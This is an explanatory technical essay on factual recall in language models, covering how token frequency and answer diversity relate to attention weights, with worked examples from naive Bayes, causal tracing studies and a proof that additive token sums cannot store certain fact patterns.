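# How the frequency and diversity of a token's answers shape attention and factual recall in language models

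## Facts, tokens and attention in a language model

Factual recall is a language model's ability to complete a sentence such as "Sam C. Mowdy's academic home was" with the right answer, here "University of Kentucky", using only what its parameters retain from training. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) invented Mowdy and 119,999 other people for *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. They gave each person a birthday, a birthplace, a university, a major and a company, and put these facts into template sentences to train small models. Because they wrote every training sentence, they knew exactly which words the models saw next to which answers.

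Some words in the prompt narrow down the answer more than others. In the training text, many different universities follow "academic home was", so the phrase indicates that the answer is a university but not which one. "Mowdy" appears with only one university, but also with one birthday, one city, one major and one employer, provided nobody else in the data has that surname. "Sam" belongs to many people, so it narrows the choice much less. An effective model would rely mostly on the surname and use the rest of the sentence only to select the university rather than the employer. Wang and colleagues offer a theory of how training leads a model to weight the words this way, and of what goes wrong when it weights them differently.

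### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes one score for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Training compares these probabilities with the token that really came next. The measure is the cross-entropy loss, which Sebastian Raschka's *next token prediction* writes as an average over all positions of

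loss = −ln p(correct next token).

A model's loss at a position is 1.39 if it gives the correct token a probability of 0.25, and 0.11 if that probability is 0.9.

Gradient descent reduces the loss by repeatedly changing each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. If "Kentucky" is correct and the model gives it 0.25 and "Arizona" 0.5, the pushes are +0.75 and −0.5. Over many examples, the pushes balance once the predicted probabilities match how often each token is correct in the training text, so the model's parameters come to reflect those frequencies.

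Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, as in (Sam C. Mowdy, university, University of Kentucky). The subject here has three main tokens, "Sam", "C." and "Mowdy". The template tokens "academic home was" express the relation, and the model predicts the answer from the position of "was". Wang and colleagues simplify by treating every answer as one token. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. They traced predictions layer by layer and found that the first token of a longer answer needs the most layers, while the later tokens emerge in much earlier layers. The simplification fits badly where many answers share a first word, as "University of Kentucky" and "University of Arizona" do, because the token that distinguishes them comes two positions later.

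### One attention head in numbers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each have an attention part and a feed-forward part. Only attention moves information between positions, so whatever "Mowdy" contributes to the prediction at "was" has to pass through it. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel.

A head multiplies each token's current vector by learned matrices to produce a key and a value. It also produces a query from the vector at "was". The head then takes the dot product of the query with each key, which is larger when the two match better. It divides the dot products by the square root of the number of entries in a key and applies softmax to get attention weights that add up to 1. Finally, it multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

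In a simplified example, the query is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the keys are (2, 1, 1, 0) for "Mowdy", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "academic" and (0, 0, 1, −1) for "home". Each value vector has two entries, the amounts that the token adds to the scores of "Kentucky" and "Arizona". In a real model, the vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and later layers process them further.

| Token | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
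|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowdy | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (3, 0) | (2.00, 0.00) |
| academic | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) | (0.24, 0.24) |
| home | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 2) | (0.00, 0.18) |
| Sum | | | 1.00 | | (2.24, 0.42) |

If these were the only two possible answers, softmax would give "Kentucky" a probability of 86%.

If the value vector of "Mowdy" shrinks to (0.03, 0) and nothing else changes, the surname still receives two thirds of the attention but adds only 0.02 to the score of "Kentucky", whose probability drops to 46%. A token's effect is its attention weight times its value vector, so the weight alone can mislead badly. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed this in BERT, an early transformer from Google. BERT's separator tokens, which mark the boundary between passages, received very large weights but had such short value vectors that they contributed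 little. (Later work calls tokens that draw large weights in a similar way attention sinks.) The paper also found that BERT gives common words shorter value vectors. A word's frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with the length of its value vector, but at only 0.06 with its attention weight. A theory that explains only attention weights therefore leaves out most of how BERT reduces the influence of common words.

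In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2 models for facts such as the birth years of basketball players and measured the length of the attention-weighted value vector that reached the final position from the player's name. This vector tended to be longer when the model answered correctly. The correlation may arise because a player's fame affects both the vector's length and the model's accuracy, since the attention weights alone predicted how popular a player was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65.

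### What the feed-forward layers do

After attention, each layer passes every position's vector separately through a feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP). The network's first matrix compares the vector with a list of learned patterns, a non-linear function damps the weak matches, and a second matrix adds an output vector for each pattern in proportion to how well it matched. The list usually has four times as many entries as the vector, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

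*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) noted that a feed-forward layer does almost the same arithmetic as a lookup memory, and conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text while its value represents the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. A feed-forward layer's keys and values are fixed parameters, whereas an attention head computes its own from each text, so the feed-forward layers are an obvious place to look for stored facts.

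### The usual account of recall

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates the standard picture with Michael Jordan. An attention head first carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Feed-forward layers at that position combine the two into one feature for the person, and that feature activates "basketball". Another attention head then carries "basketball" to the end of the prompt. The name Sam C. Mowdy would be combined at "Mowdy", its last token and the only one of its tokens that can attend to all the others.

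Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 1,000 facts. Adding random noise to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then kept the noise but restored a single internal state to its clean value, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. At the last subject token, restoring a middle feed-forward layer recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject and that attention copies the result to the end of the prompt.

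Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention between positions in GPT-2 and GPT-J. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. They described three steps: early feed-forward layers enrich the last subject token with many attributes, information about the relation reaches the final position, and attention there extracts the attribute that fits. They saw this extraction in about 70% of predictions. The heads that performed it often held subject-to-attribute mappings in their own parameters, so in this account attention stores some factual associations as well as moving information between positions.

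*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two active sites (early layers at the subject and later layers at the final position) in every text-only language model it tested. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) split the output of each attention head by source token and trained a simple classifier to tell five relations apart. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the classifier was 91% accurate with the heads' complete output, but 65% accurate with only the part from the subject's last token. This suggests that much of the information about the relation reaches the final position from other tokens.

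### Where Qwen models differ

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the older tests on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In GPT and LLaMA models, restoring the early feed-forward layers at the last subject token generally helped most, as before. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring the early attention layers also had a strong effect. In the 1.5-billion-parameter versions, it had a stronger effect than restoring the feed-forward layers. DeepSeek models built on LLaMA behaved like LLaMA.

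Their second test gave a different result. After restoring the subject's state, they reset one component to its noisy value at the layer where the effects were most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this removed 8% of the effect when the component was attention and 84% when it was the feed-forward layer. The figure for attention in GPT-2 XL was 31%, so by this measure Qwen depends less on early attention. Choe and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between the tests to the fact that information one attention layer fails to carry can reach its destination through another. In a third test, they blanked out five consecutive layers of one component at a time and counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked tokens were still related to the subject. Blocking early attention greatly reduced this number in the Qwen models, as the first test had suggested.

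The pattern has exceptions in both directions. GPT-2 Large also relies on early attention, LLaMA-3.2-3B does so in the blanking test, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. The pattern held when the subjects were single tokens, which is evidence against the idea that Qwen's early attention only assembles the pieces of a name. Feed-forward layer size, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary each failed to explain the difference between models. With two tests for and one against, the evidence supports the claim that early attention contributes to recall in Qwen models, but not that the feed-forward layers no longer do.

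This difference matters because Wang and colleagues ran many of their experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their theory has one table of parameters for stored knowledge and another for attention. They liken the first to a real model's feed-forward layers and the second to its attention layers, but this correspondence is looser in a Qwen model.

### Three meanings of "where a fact is stored"

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) question whether any one layer holds a fact, though much of the literature tries to find that layer. They searched LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest sets of layers that had to process the subject for the right answer to appear. The sets averaged about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding, and often skipped layers. For about 80% of facts they found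 a second set that also worked, though they could not tell whether the models normally use it. They call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading".

Researchers have also asked which weight matrix holds a fact. Meng and colleagues treated the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as an associative memory, in which multiplying the matrix by a vector that represents the subject gives a vector that represents the subject's properties. By altering one such matrix, they could make GPT-2 XL place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test, their method installed the new answer 99.8% of the time. But Hochman and colleagues argue that an edit can work at any stage the computation must pass through, so a successful edit is weaker evidence of where a fact is stored than it seems. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*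 (2024) showed that a matrix with d rows and d columns can hold close to d² associations. This is far more than it has rows or columns, so the associations have to share the same weights.

The theory of Wang and colleagues concerns the entry that a single token has in a matrix. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a similar matrix, in which looking up a token returns the logarithm of the probability of each token that may follow it. Wang and colleagues use a one-layer model whose knowledge is a matrix with a row for each answer and a column for each token. The column for token s is its support vector, y_s. In their toy example, the token "John" has an entry of −0.8 for the answer "Math" and an attention weight of 0.2, so it lowers the score of "Math" by 0.16.

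On this view, the information about Mowdy's university is spread across the columns for "Sam", "C.", "Mowdy", "academic" and "home", and attention determines how much each column counts. This part of the theory fits least well with the multi-layer account, in which a model first merges the tokens of a name and then looks up the person, because a table with one column per token has no column for "Sam C. Mowdy". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain how several tokens combine into a higher-level concept.

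They claim that training breaks facts down into frequencies and stores them token by token, so the column for "Mowdy" reflects how often each answer occurred in sentences containing "Mowdy". They also claim that tokens with less diverse answers end up with larger attention weights, so "Mowdy", which occurred with only a few answers, ends up with a large weight, and "home", which occurred with many, ends up with a small one.

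## How often a token appears and how many answers follow it

Testing whether tokens with fewer answers receive more attention requires an exact definition of "fewer answers". A token's frequency is the number of training examples that contain it. Its answer distribution is the share of those examples that has each answer. If 1,000 training sentences contain "home" and 250 of them end with "Kentucky", the share of "Kentucky" is 0.25. Wang and colleagues record both frequency and answer distribution by giving each token a multiset of answers, a collection that keeps repeats.

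### Three measures of diversity

The simplest measure is the number of distinct answers. It takes no account of how common each one is.

Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, proposed squaring the shares and adding up the results:

concentration = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

Concentration equals the probability that two randomly chosen examples have the same answer. With k possible answers, it ranges from 1/k, when all are equally common, to 1, when only one occurs. Simpson's formula applies to any population sorted into groups and is nearly the same as a statistic from Yule's earlier work on literary vocabulary. Wang and colleagues cite Simpson for their Diversity Index but use a different formula.

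The third measure is entropy, which goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 for a single answer and log₂ k for k equally common ones, so it rises with diversity, while concentration falls. A model that predicts the answer from this token alone cannot have an average loss below the token's entropy. Cross-entropy loss uses natural logarithms, so one bit equals 0.69 in the loss's units, and four equally common answers (2 bits) mean a loss of at least 1.39.

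### Four tokens and four answers

Suppose that only four universities exist and that every sentence in the training text is about where someone studied.

| Token | Times seen | Kentucky | Arizona | Mississippi | Florida | Distinct answers | Concentration | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a surname | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B, "home" | 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
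| C, "Lexington" | 1,000 | 970 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| D, "matriculated" | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

For "Lexington", the city that is home to the University of Kentucky, the concentration is 0.97² + 3 × 0.01² = 0.9412. The entropy is 0.242 bits, with 0.043 from the main answer and 0.199 from the other three combined.

"Home" and "Lexington" appear equally often and have the same number of distinct answers. But guessing "Kentucky" from "Lexington" alone would be right 97% of the time, while a guess from "home" alone would be right 25% of the time. The surname and "matriculated" are both rare, but the surname determines the answer, while "matriculated" doesn't narrow it down. Frequency and diversity can therefore vary independently, except that a token cannot have more distinct answers than appearances.

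Concentration and entropy can also rank the diversity of two tokens differently. The three rare answers of "Lexington" contribute only 0.0003 to its concentration but more than four fifths of its entropy. A token with one answer 75% of the time and 25 others 1% of the time each is less diverse by concentration than a token with two equally common answers (0.57 against 0.50), but more diverse by entropy (1.97 bits against 1). A prediction about attention may therefore depend on the choice of measure when a token has many rare answers.

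None of the three measures shows how much information a token adds beyond the overall frequencies of the answers. If the four universities are equally common overall, seeing "Lexington" reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 0.24. If instead 97% of all people in the data went to Kentucky and 1% to each of the others, "Lexington" has the same concentration but adds no information.

### Rare words and informative words

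In real text, more frequent words are usually also more widely spread. Church and Gale, in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)* (1995), examined 85,432 Associated Press news stories from 1989. They measured a word's spread across stories rather than answers, but the statistical problem is similar. Across 193 words, the logarithm of a word's frequency had a correlation of −0.994 with its inverse document frequency, which is higher for words that occur in fewer stories.

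Even so, equally frequent words differed a lot in how many stories they appeared in. "Somewhat" occurred 1,013 times in 979 stories, and "boycott" occurred 1,009 times in only 676. Random scattering would have put each word in about 1,000 stories. A story that contains "boycott" is probably about a boycott, whereas one that contains "somewhat" could be about anything. The difference is unlikely to be an accident of one year's news, because the scores for 53 words with about 1,000 uses each correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 from one year to the next between 1988 and 1992.

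A correlation between attention and answer diversity could thus partly reflect frequency. Comparing equally frequent tokens, as Church and Gale did, would separate the effect of diversity from that of frequency.

Yang and Pedersen, in *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization* (1997), provide more direct evidence that rare words are not always informative. They compared ways of choosing which words a program should use to sort news articles by topic. A measure biased towards rare words did relatively poorly. Another measure let them discard up to 98% of the distinct words while improving accuracy, and discarding words that occur in few documents worked about as well. These results may not apply to recalling facts about individuals, since a rare surname that doesn't help a program recognise an article about grain prices may still be essential for recalling where a person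 with that name studied.

Rare tokens also tend to look less diverse than they are. A token that appears once has a concentration of 1, however many answers it could have. If a token has four equally likely answers and its appearances are independent, the chance that it shows only one answer is 25% after two appearances, about 6% after three, and about 1 in 260,000 after ten. After eight appearances, its sum of squared shares would average 0.34, although the true concentration is 0.25. Simpson's correction for small samples replaces each squared share with n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)), where n is the number of times an answer occurs and N is the token's frequency.

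The correction assumes independent draws, but examples in training text often aren't independent. Ten sentences with the same surname may all be about one person, in which case they all repeat the same university and provide no evidence about the next person with that surname.

### Distinct and common tokens

In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) call a token distinct if it occurs with exactly one next token and common if it occurs with more than one, as "the", "this" and "which" do. They prove that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, distinct tokens gain attention during training and common tokens lose it under certain conditions.

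By this definition, the surname in the table is distinct, while "home", "Lexington" and "matriculated" are all common, even though "Lexington" predicts the answer almost as well as the surname does. A single error in the training text can also move a token from one class to the other. If 999 of a token's 1,000 examples have one answer and the last has another, the token is common, despite a concentration of 0.998. Every token that appears only once is distinct. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that some tokens seem distinct in a small dataset but are really common, and that, according to their theory, a larger dataset suppresses these tokens.

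The definition causes more problems with the biographies that Wang and colleagues generated. In their main setting, each person has five biographies of five sentences. If nobody else is called Mowdy, the surname occurs in 25 sentences, five for each of Mowdy's five attributes. Across these sentences it has five answers, a concentration of 0.2 and an entropy of 2.3 bits, so "Mowdy" counts as a common token. It counts as distinct only if we consider the university sentences separately.

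Tian and colleagues suggest a local version of their definition that counts only sequences ending in the same token. This would help if each kind of question ended in a different word. But Wang and colleagues' theoretical model assumes that the same token, such as "was", precedes every answer, so the local count is still five.

Graded measures such as concentration and entropy distinguish the surname "Mowdy" from template words. If the data contained 100 equally common universities, a word found only in university templates would have a concentration of 0.01 and an entropy of 6.6 bits, so its answers would be far more diverse than those for "Mowdy".

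The parts of a name also differ in frequency and answer diversity. Wang and colleagues drew middle initials at random from 26 letters, so about 3,850 of the 100,000 people in the pre-training data share the initial "C.", which appears in roughly 96,000 sentences. Each university template appears in about 5,000 sentences if all 100 are used equally often. The answers that occur with "C." cover all five attributes and are probably more diverse than those that occur with a university template. If diversity determines attention, "C." should receive little, even though it is part of the subject.

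### Many answers to one question

The template word "home" has many answers because it occurs in questions about many people, each of whom attended one university. "Name a city in France" is a single question with several correct answers, such as Paris, Lyon and Marseille. The two cases can produce identical answer distributions, but they differ in how much uncertainty remains given the whole prompt. Adding "Mowdy" to "academic home was" reduces the entropy to zero, while no word in the question about France singles out one city.

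A token with many correct answers may still be the most useful one in its prompt. "France" occurs with many cities, but "city" occurs with the cities of every country, so "France" has less diverse answers.

In a third case, several answers describe the same fact. *InFact* (2025) distinguishes questions with several distinct answers, such as which awards Barack Obama has received, from questions whose answers differ in their level of detail. Obama's birthplace, for example, can be a particular hospital, Honolulu or the United States. Counting these as three answers makes the answers that follow his name look more diverse than they are, because he has only one birthplace.

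In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how models handle questions with several correct answers. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and kept only cases where all three answers were correct.

| Questions | Subjects | Llama, all three correct | Mistral, all three correct |
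|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 122 (72.6%) | 116 (69.0%) |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 261 (12.6%) | 206 (9.9%) |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 (14.6%) | 965 (11.0%) |

Strict marking explains some of the low scores. "Mission: Impossible", for instance, counted as wrong if the list contained only "Mission: Impossible – Fallout".

The models produce such a list by retrieving all the answers at each step and then ruling out those already given, rather than by retrieving one new answer each time. Yan and Jia showed this by converting the output of each attention and feed-forward layer at the final position into scores for the possible next tokens. In the middle layers, attention mainly raised the score of the subject, such as the country's name. From the middle layers on, the feed-forward layers raised the scores of all three answers, including any already listed.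 From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the scores of the earlier answers, and the feed-forward layers strengthened this effect.

Three further tests showed which words in the prompt were responsible. In Meng and colleagues' noise-and-restore test, restoring an internal state raised the probability of the next answer by up to about 0.55, whether the noise had been added to the subject or to the earlier answers. Yan and Jia then isolated the part of each attention layer's output that came from particular words. The part from the earlier answers lowered those answers' scores. But when Yan and Jia cut the final position's attention to the earlier answers, the feed-forward layers also gave less support to new ones. For example, having "Paris" on the list makes a second "Paris" less likely and helps the model produce "Lyon". Yan and Jia suggest that the model reuses what it retrieved when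 it produced the first answer.

The overall pattern held for both models and all three kinds of question, although the direct effect of attention in raising the answers' scores was much clearer for cities than for songs or films. Yan and Jia used one prompt wording for each combination of model and kind of question, and they chose not to examine wrong answers. They also could not fully separate the layers that retrieve an answer from those that amplify one already retrieved.

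The models attend to earlier answers, such as "Paris", and this attention lowers those answers' scores. This is the important result for a theory of attention, because it means a large attention weight can go with a negative entry in a token's support vector.

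## Storing facts as token-by-answer frequencies

### One table of support

In the one-layer model of Wang and colleagues, token s supports answer o by the amount y_(o,s), its entry in the matrix Y of support vectors, and has an attention weight z_s. This weight is the same in every prompt, because the token before the answer never changes. The model adds up the weighted support from the L tokens of the prompt,

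score(o) = z₁ y_(o,1) + z₂ y_(o,2) + … + z_L y_(o,L),

and applies softmax to the scores. It has no feed-forward layer, it ignores word order, and its attention weights need not add up to 1 (a simplification called linear attention).

A training sentence changes only the columns of the tokens it contains. Each of these columns receives the usual push on the answers' scores, multiplied by the learning rate η and the token's attention weight z_s. Wang and colleagues assume that Y learns much faster than the attention weights, so they treat those weights as fixed when calculating Y's final value.

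### The reference state is naive Bayes

They propose a target for Y, the reference state U, whose entries satisfy

z_s u_(o,s) = ln Pr(s | o) + (1/L) ln Pr(o).

Here Pr(o) is the share of all training examples that have the answer o, and Pr(s | o) is the share of those examples that contain the token s. Adding this up over the L tokens of a prompt turns the second term into a single ln Pr(o):

score(o) = ln Pr(o) + ln Pr(s₁ | o) + … + ln Pr(s_L | o).

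Softmax then gives each answer a probability proportional to Pr(o) × Pr(s₁ | o) × … × Pr(s_L | o). This is naive Bayes, an old method for classifying texts by their words. It is called naive because it assumes the tokens are independent once the answer is known. If that assumption holds, the formula is Bayes' rule, and no predictor that sees the same tokens can do better.

The reference state uses Pr(s | o), the share of answer o's examples that contain token s, which is the reverse of the token's answer distribution, Pr(o | s). Bayes' rule connects the two: ln Pr(s | o) = ln Pr(o | s) − ln Pr(o) + ln Pr(s). The last term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the softmax. A token therefore supports an answer to the extent that the answer is more common among the token's examples than in the data as a whole. Unlike concentration and entropy, the reference state accounts for how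 common each answer is overall.

The formula determines only the product of attention and support. Doubling z_s and halving every entry of y_s leaves all predictions unchanged, so the reference state alone does not explain why some tokens get more attention. Wang and colleagues derive these differences in attention from a quantity that stays constant during training.

The formula also fails when a token never occurs with an answer. If no Mowdy in the data went to Arizona, Pr(Mowdy | Arizona) is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Training can keep lowering the entry, more and more slowly, but the entry never reaches minus infinity. Most surnames never occur with most universities, so Y cannot reach much of the reference state.

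### Two vague clues that pick one answer

Suppose there are four possible answers, two universities and two birthplaces, each correct in a quarter of the examples. A few other people share the surname "Mowdy". It appears in 8% of the examples for Kentucky and for New York, and in 1% of those for Arizona and for Fontana, a city in California. The word "home" appears in 40% of the examples for each university and in 5% of those for each city. For a prompt with just these two tokens, the reference state gives:

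| Answer | Support from "Mowdy" | Support from "home" | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | −3.22 | −1.61 | −4.83 | 79% |
| Arizona | −5.30 | −1.61 | −6.91 | 10% |
| New York | −3.22 | −3.69 | −6.91 | 10% |
| Fontana | −5.30 | −3.69 | −8.99 | 1% |

The entry for "Mowdy" and "Kentucky", for example, is ln 0.08 + ½ ln 0.25 = −3.22. Every entry is negative, but only the differences within a column matter. Only Kentucky has strong support from both tokens. The surname alone would give Kentucky and New York 44% each, and "home" alone would give the two universities 44% each.

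### How training approaches the reference state

Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues concerns the error e_s = y_s − u_s, the gap between a token's current column and its target. After T training steps,

e_s(T) ≈ [∏ (I − η z_s δ_s(t) H(t))] e_s(0) + Σ η z_s δ_s(t) [∏ (I − η z_s δ_s(τ) H(τ))] ξ(t).

The first product and the sum run over all steps t, and the product inside the sum runs over the steps τ after t. δ_s(t) is the number of times the token appears at step t, and I is the identity matrix. H(t) is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p lists the best possible predicted probabilities for the prompt at step t. ξ(t) is the difference between the answer that came next and those probabilities.

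The initial error shrinks every time the token appears. Each example also pushes the column slightly, because it shows one answer while the best prediction may be spread over several. These pushes average to zero but never stop, so the column ends up oscillating around its target.

Near the optimum, concentrated predictions converge more slowly because they make the largest eigenvalue of H small. Wang and colleagues conclude from the same small eigenvalue that a model learns quickly about an informative token such as "John", but a case with two answers shows the opposite effect. If the answers have probabilities p and 1 − p, the only non-zero eigenvalue is λ = 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.02 at p = 0.99. Each appearance of the token multiplies the error by 1 − η z_s λ. With η z_s = 0.1, halving the error takes about 14 appearances at p = 0.5 and about 350 at p = 0.99.

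The paper's conclusion is easier to defend for the start of training, where the approximation behind the theorem does not apply. Suppose both scores start at zero, the attention weight is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and p = 0.99. On average, the predicted probability of the right answer reaches 90% after about 54 appearances but needs about 360 to reach 98%, so it rises quickly at first and then approaches the correct 99% slowly. At p = 0.5 there is nothing to learn, since equal scores are already correct.

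The eigenvalue also depends on the whole prompt rather than on one token. "Sam C. Mowdy's academic home was" has a single right answer, so H is close to zero for both "home" and "Mowdy". The theorem therefore doesn't show that, within a prompt, the model learns the less diverse token's column faster.

Wang and colleagues also tie the size of the oscillation to the eigenvalues of H. In the two-answer case, however, the strength of the pull back to the target and the variance of the random pushes are both proportional to 2p(1 − p). These effects cancel out, so the error's long-run variance is about η/2 for any p.

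The proof has another gap because its derivation includes only a token's own error. The prediction depends on the sum of the support from all tokens, so an error in the column for "home" also affects the updates to the column for "Mowdy". If the column for "Mowdy" gives Kentucky too much support and the column for "home" gives it too little by the same amount, the prediction for that prompt is right and training on that sentence corrects neither column.

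### Tokens that come in groups

Wang and colleagues justify the independence assumption by supposing that the answer comes first and influences both the name and the relation. For instance, a person born in China is more likely to be called "Chen". The assumption works well for the names and relations in their biographies. If the answer is "University of Kentucky", the relation must be "university", so the name adds no information about the relation.

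It fails for words within a template. "Academic" and "home" appear together in "academic home was", and if they never appear apart, the second word adds no information to the first, but naive Bayes still counts both as evidence. Adding "academic" to the example above, with the same frequencies as "home", therefore moves Kentucky from 79% to 88% and New York from 10% to 1%.

The error grows with the length of the template. Of the 100 templates for each attribute, 20 have between 40 and 50 tokens, while a name has about three. Suppose a template of 45 tokens occurs by chance 10% more often with Arizona than with other universities, and its words occur nowhere else. Counting this surplus once for each token would multiply the odds of Arizona by about 73.

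Training would not produce this mistake. Gradient descent reduces the error of the final prediction, so it adjusts the total support from words that always occur together, and many ways of dividing that total among them give the same predictions. Y would then converge to a value other than U. It would still reflect how often tokens and answers occur together, but the exact formula for its entries would not hold.

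### Four facts that no sum can store

Suppose Ann was born in Paris and died in Rome, while Bob was born in Rome and died in Paris. Let a be the amount by which "Ann" supports Paris over Rome, after multiplying by its attention weight, and define b for "Bob", n for "born" and d for "died" in the same way. The model gets all four facts right only if

- a + n > 0 (Ann was born in Paris),
- a + d < 0 (Ann died in Rome),
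- b + n < 0 (Bob was born in Rome),
- b + d > 0 (Bob died in Paris).

Multiplying the second and third inequalities by −1 turns them into "greater than" inequalities. Adding all four then cancels every letter and leaves 0 > 0, which is impossible, so no choice of support and attention weights can store these facts.

Words that appear in all four prompts, such as "was", don't help, because their contributions cancel too. Softmax attention with a single head doesn't help either, because it divides all the weights in a prompt by the same positive number, and this cannot change which city scores higher. With linear attention, the proof covers any number of heads, since adding several sums gives another sum.

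The facts cannot be recovered from the frequencies alone. "Ann", "Bob", "born" and "died" each occur once with Paris and once with Rome, so all four have the same answer distribution, and naive Bayes gives both cities 50% every time. Naive Bayes assumes that words are independent given the answer, but among the examples with the answer "Paris", "Ann" always comes with "born" and "Bob" with "died".

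### Keeping the answers apart

One way to avoid the problem is to assume that no two relations share an answer. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* makes this assumption explicitly, with presidents and capitals as its example. Adding scores is then enough to identify the correct answer. If a name adds 1 to the score of each of the person's answers, and a relation adds 1 to every answer of the right kind, the correct answer scores 2 and no other answer scores more than 1.

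Wang and colleagues arranged their data to fit this condition. They removed the city of each person's employer from the dataset they adapted, because its possible answers overlapped with those for another attribute. Their experiments therefore leave out the kind of fact that their one-layer model cannot represent. Such facts are common in ordinary text, because people are born, study, work and die in the same cities.

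Separate answer sets also don't help with names made of shared parts. Suppose Ann Lee and Bob Ray went to Kentucky, and Ann Ray and Bob Lee went to Arizona. The question is the same for all four people, so its words add the same amount each time. The proof therefore applies with "Lee" and "Ray" in place of "born" and "died". The model needs either a name part that alone identifies the person or a step that combines the parts before the lookup.

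### Storing the pair instead

A feed-forward layer after attention removes the limit because it can respond to a combination of tokens. One unit could output max(0, Ann + born − 1), where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not, so the unit is active only when both words are present. If this unit adds 1 to the score of Paris, a second unit does the same for "Bob" and "died", and Rome has a constant score of 0.5, then all four answers are right.

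Wang and colleagues argue that their analysis extends to models with feed-forward layers, since Y can absorb the layer's parameters if we relax the non-linear function. But without that function, the unit above would output Ann + born − 1, which is just another sum. Relaxing the function makes the mathematics manageable, but it removes the non-linearity that lets the unit store the pair.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* constructs two types of one-layer model, one with attention only and one with an added feed-forward layer, and works out how large each must be. Each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token among irrelevant tokens, which attention filters out in both models. In the attention-only model, the value and output matrices map each subject or relation to a combination of all its possible answers, and the model adds the two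 combinations. The other model adds the subject and relation vectors and passes the sum to the feed-forward layer, which maps each pair to its answer.

With S subjects, R relations and at most D answers per relation, the requirements are as follows, up to logarithmic factors:

| Design | Length of a token's vector | Total size of attention heads | Feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | at least R and at least D | at least S + R | none |
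| With feed-forward layer | grows only logarithmically | at least S + R | width × vector length at least S × R |

Any model that answers every question correctly needs roughly S × R × log D bits, so the feed-forward design is close to the best possible. In experiments, the largest set of facts a model could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to its total parameter count. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, models could also exchange feed-forward parameters for attention parameters and keep accuracy close to 100%, as long as they kept enough attention to filter the prompt. This flexibility may partly explain why Choe and colleagues found different balances between the two components in different model families, although trained models need not use either design.

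### Vectors that overlap

In the matrix Y, training can change every token-answer entry independently. A real model has far fewer parameters than such a matrix has entries. Pythia-160M, a small open model that Wang and colleagues also trained, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a full table would need 2.5 billion entries. Its token vectors have 768 entries, and a matrix that maps one of these vectors to another has about 590,000 entries.

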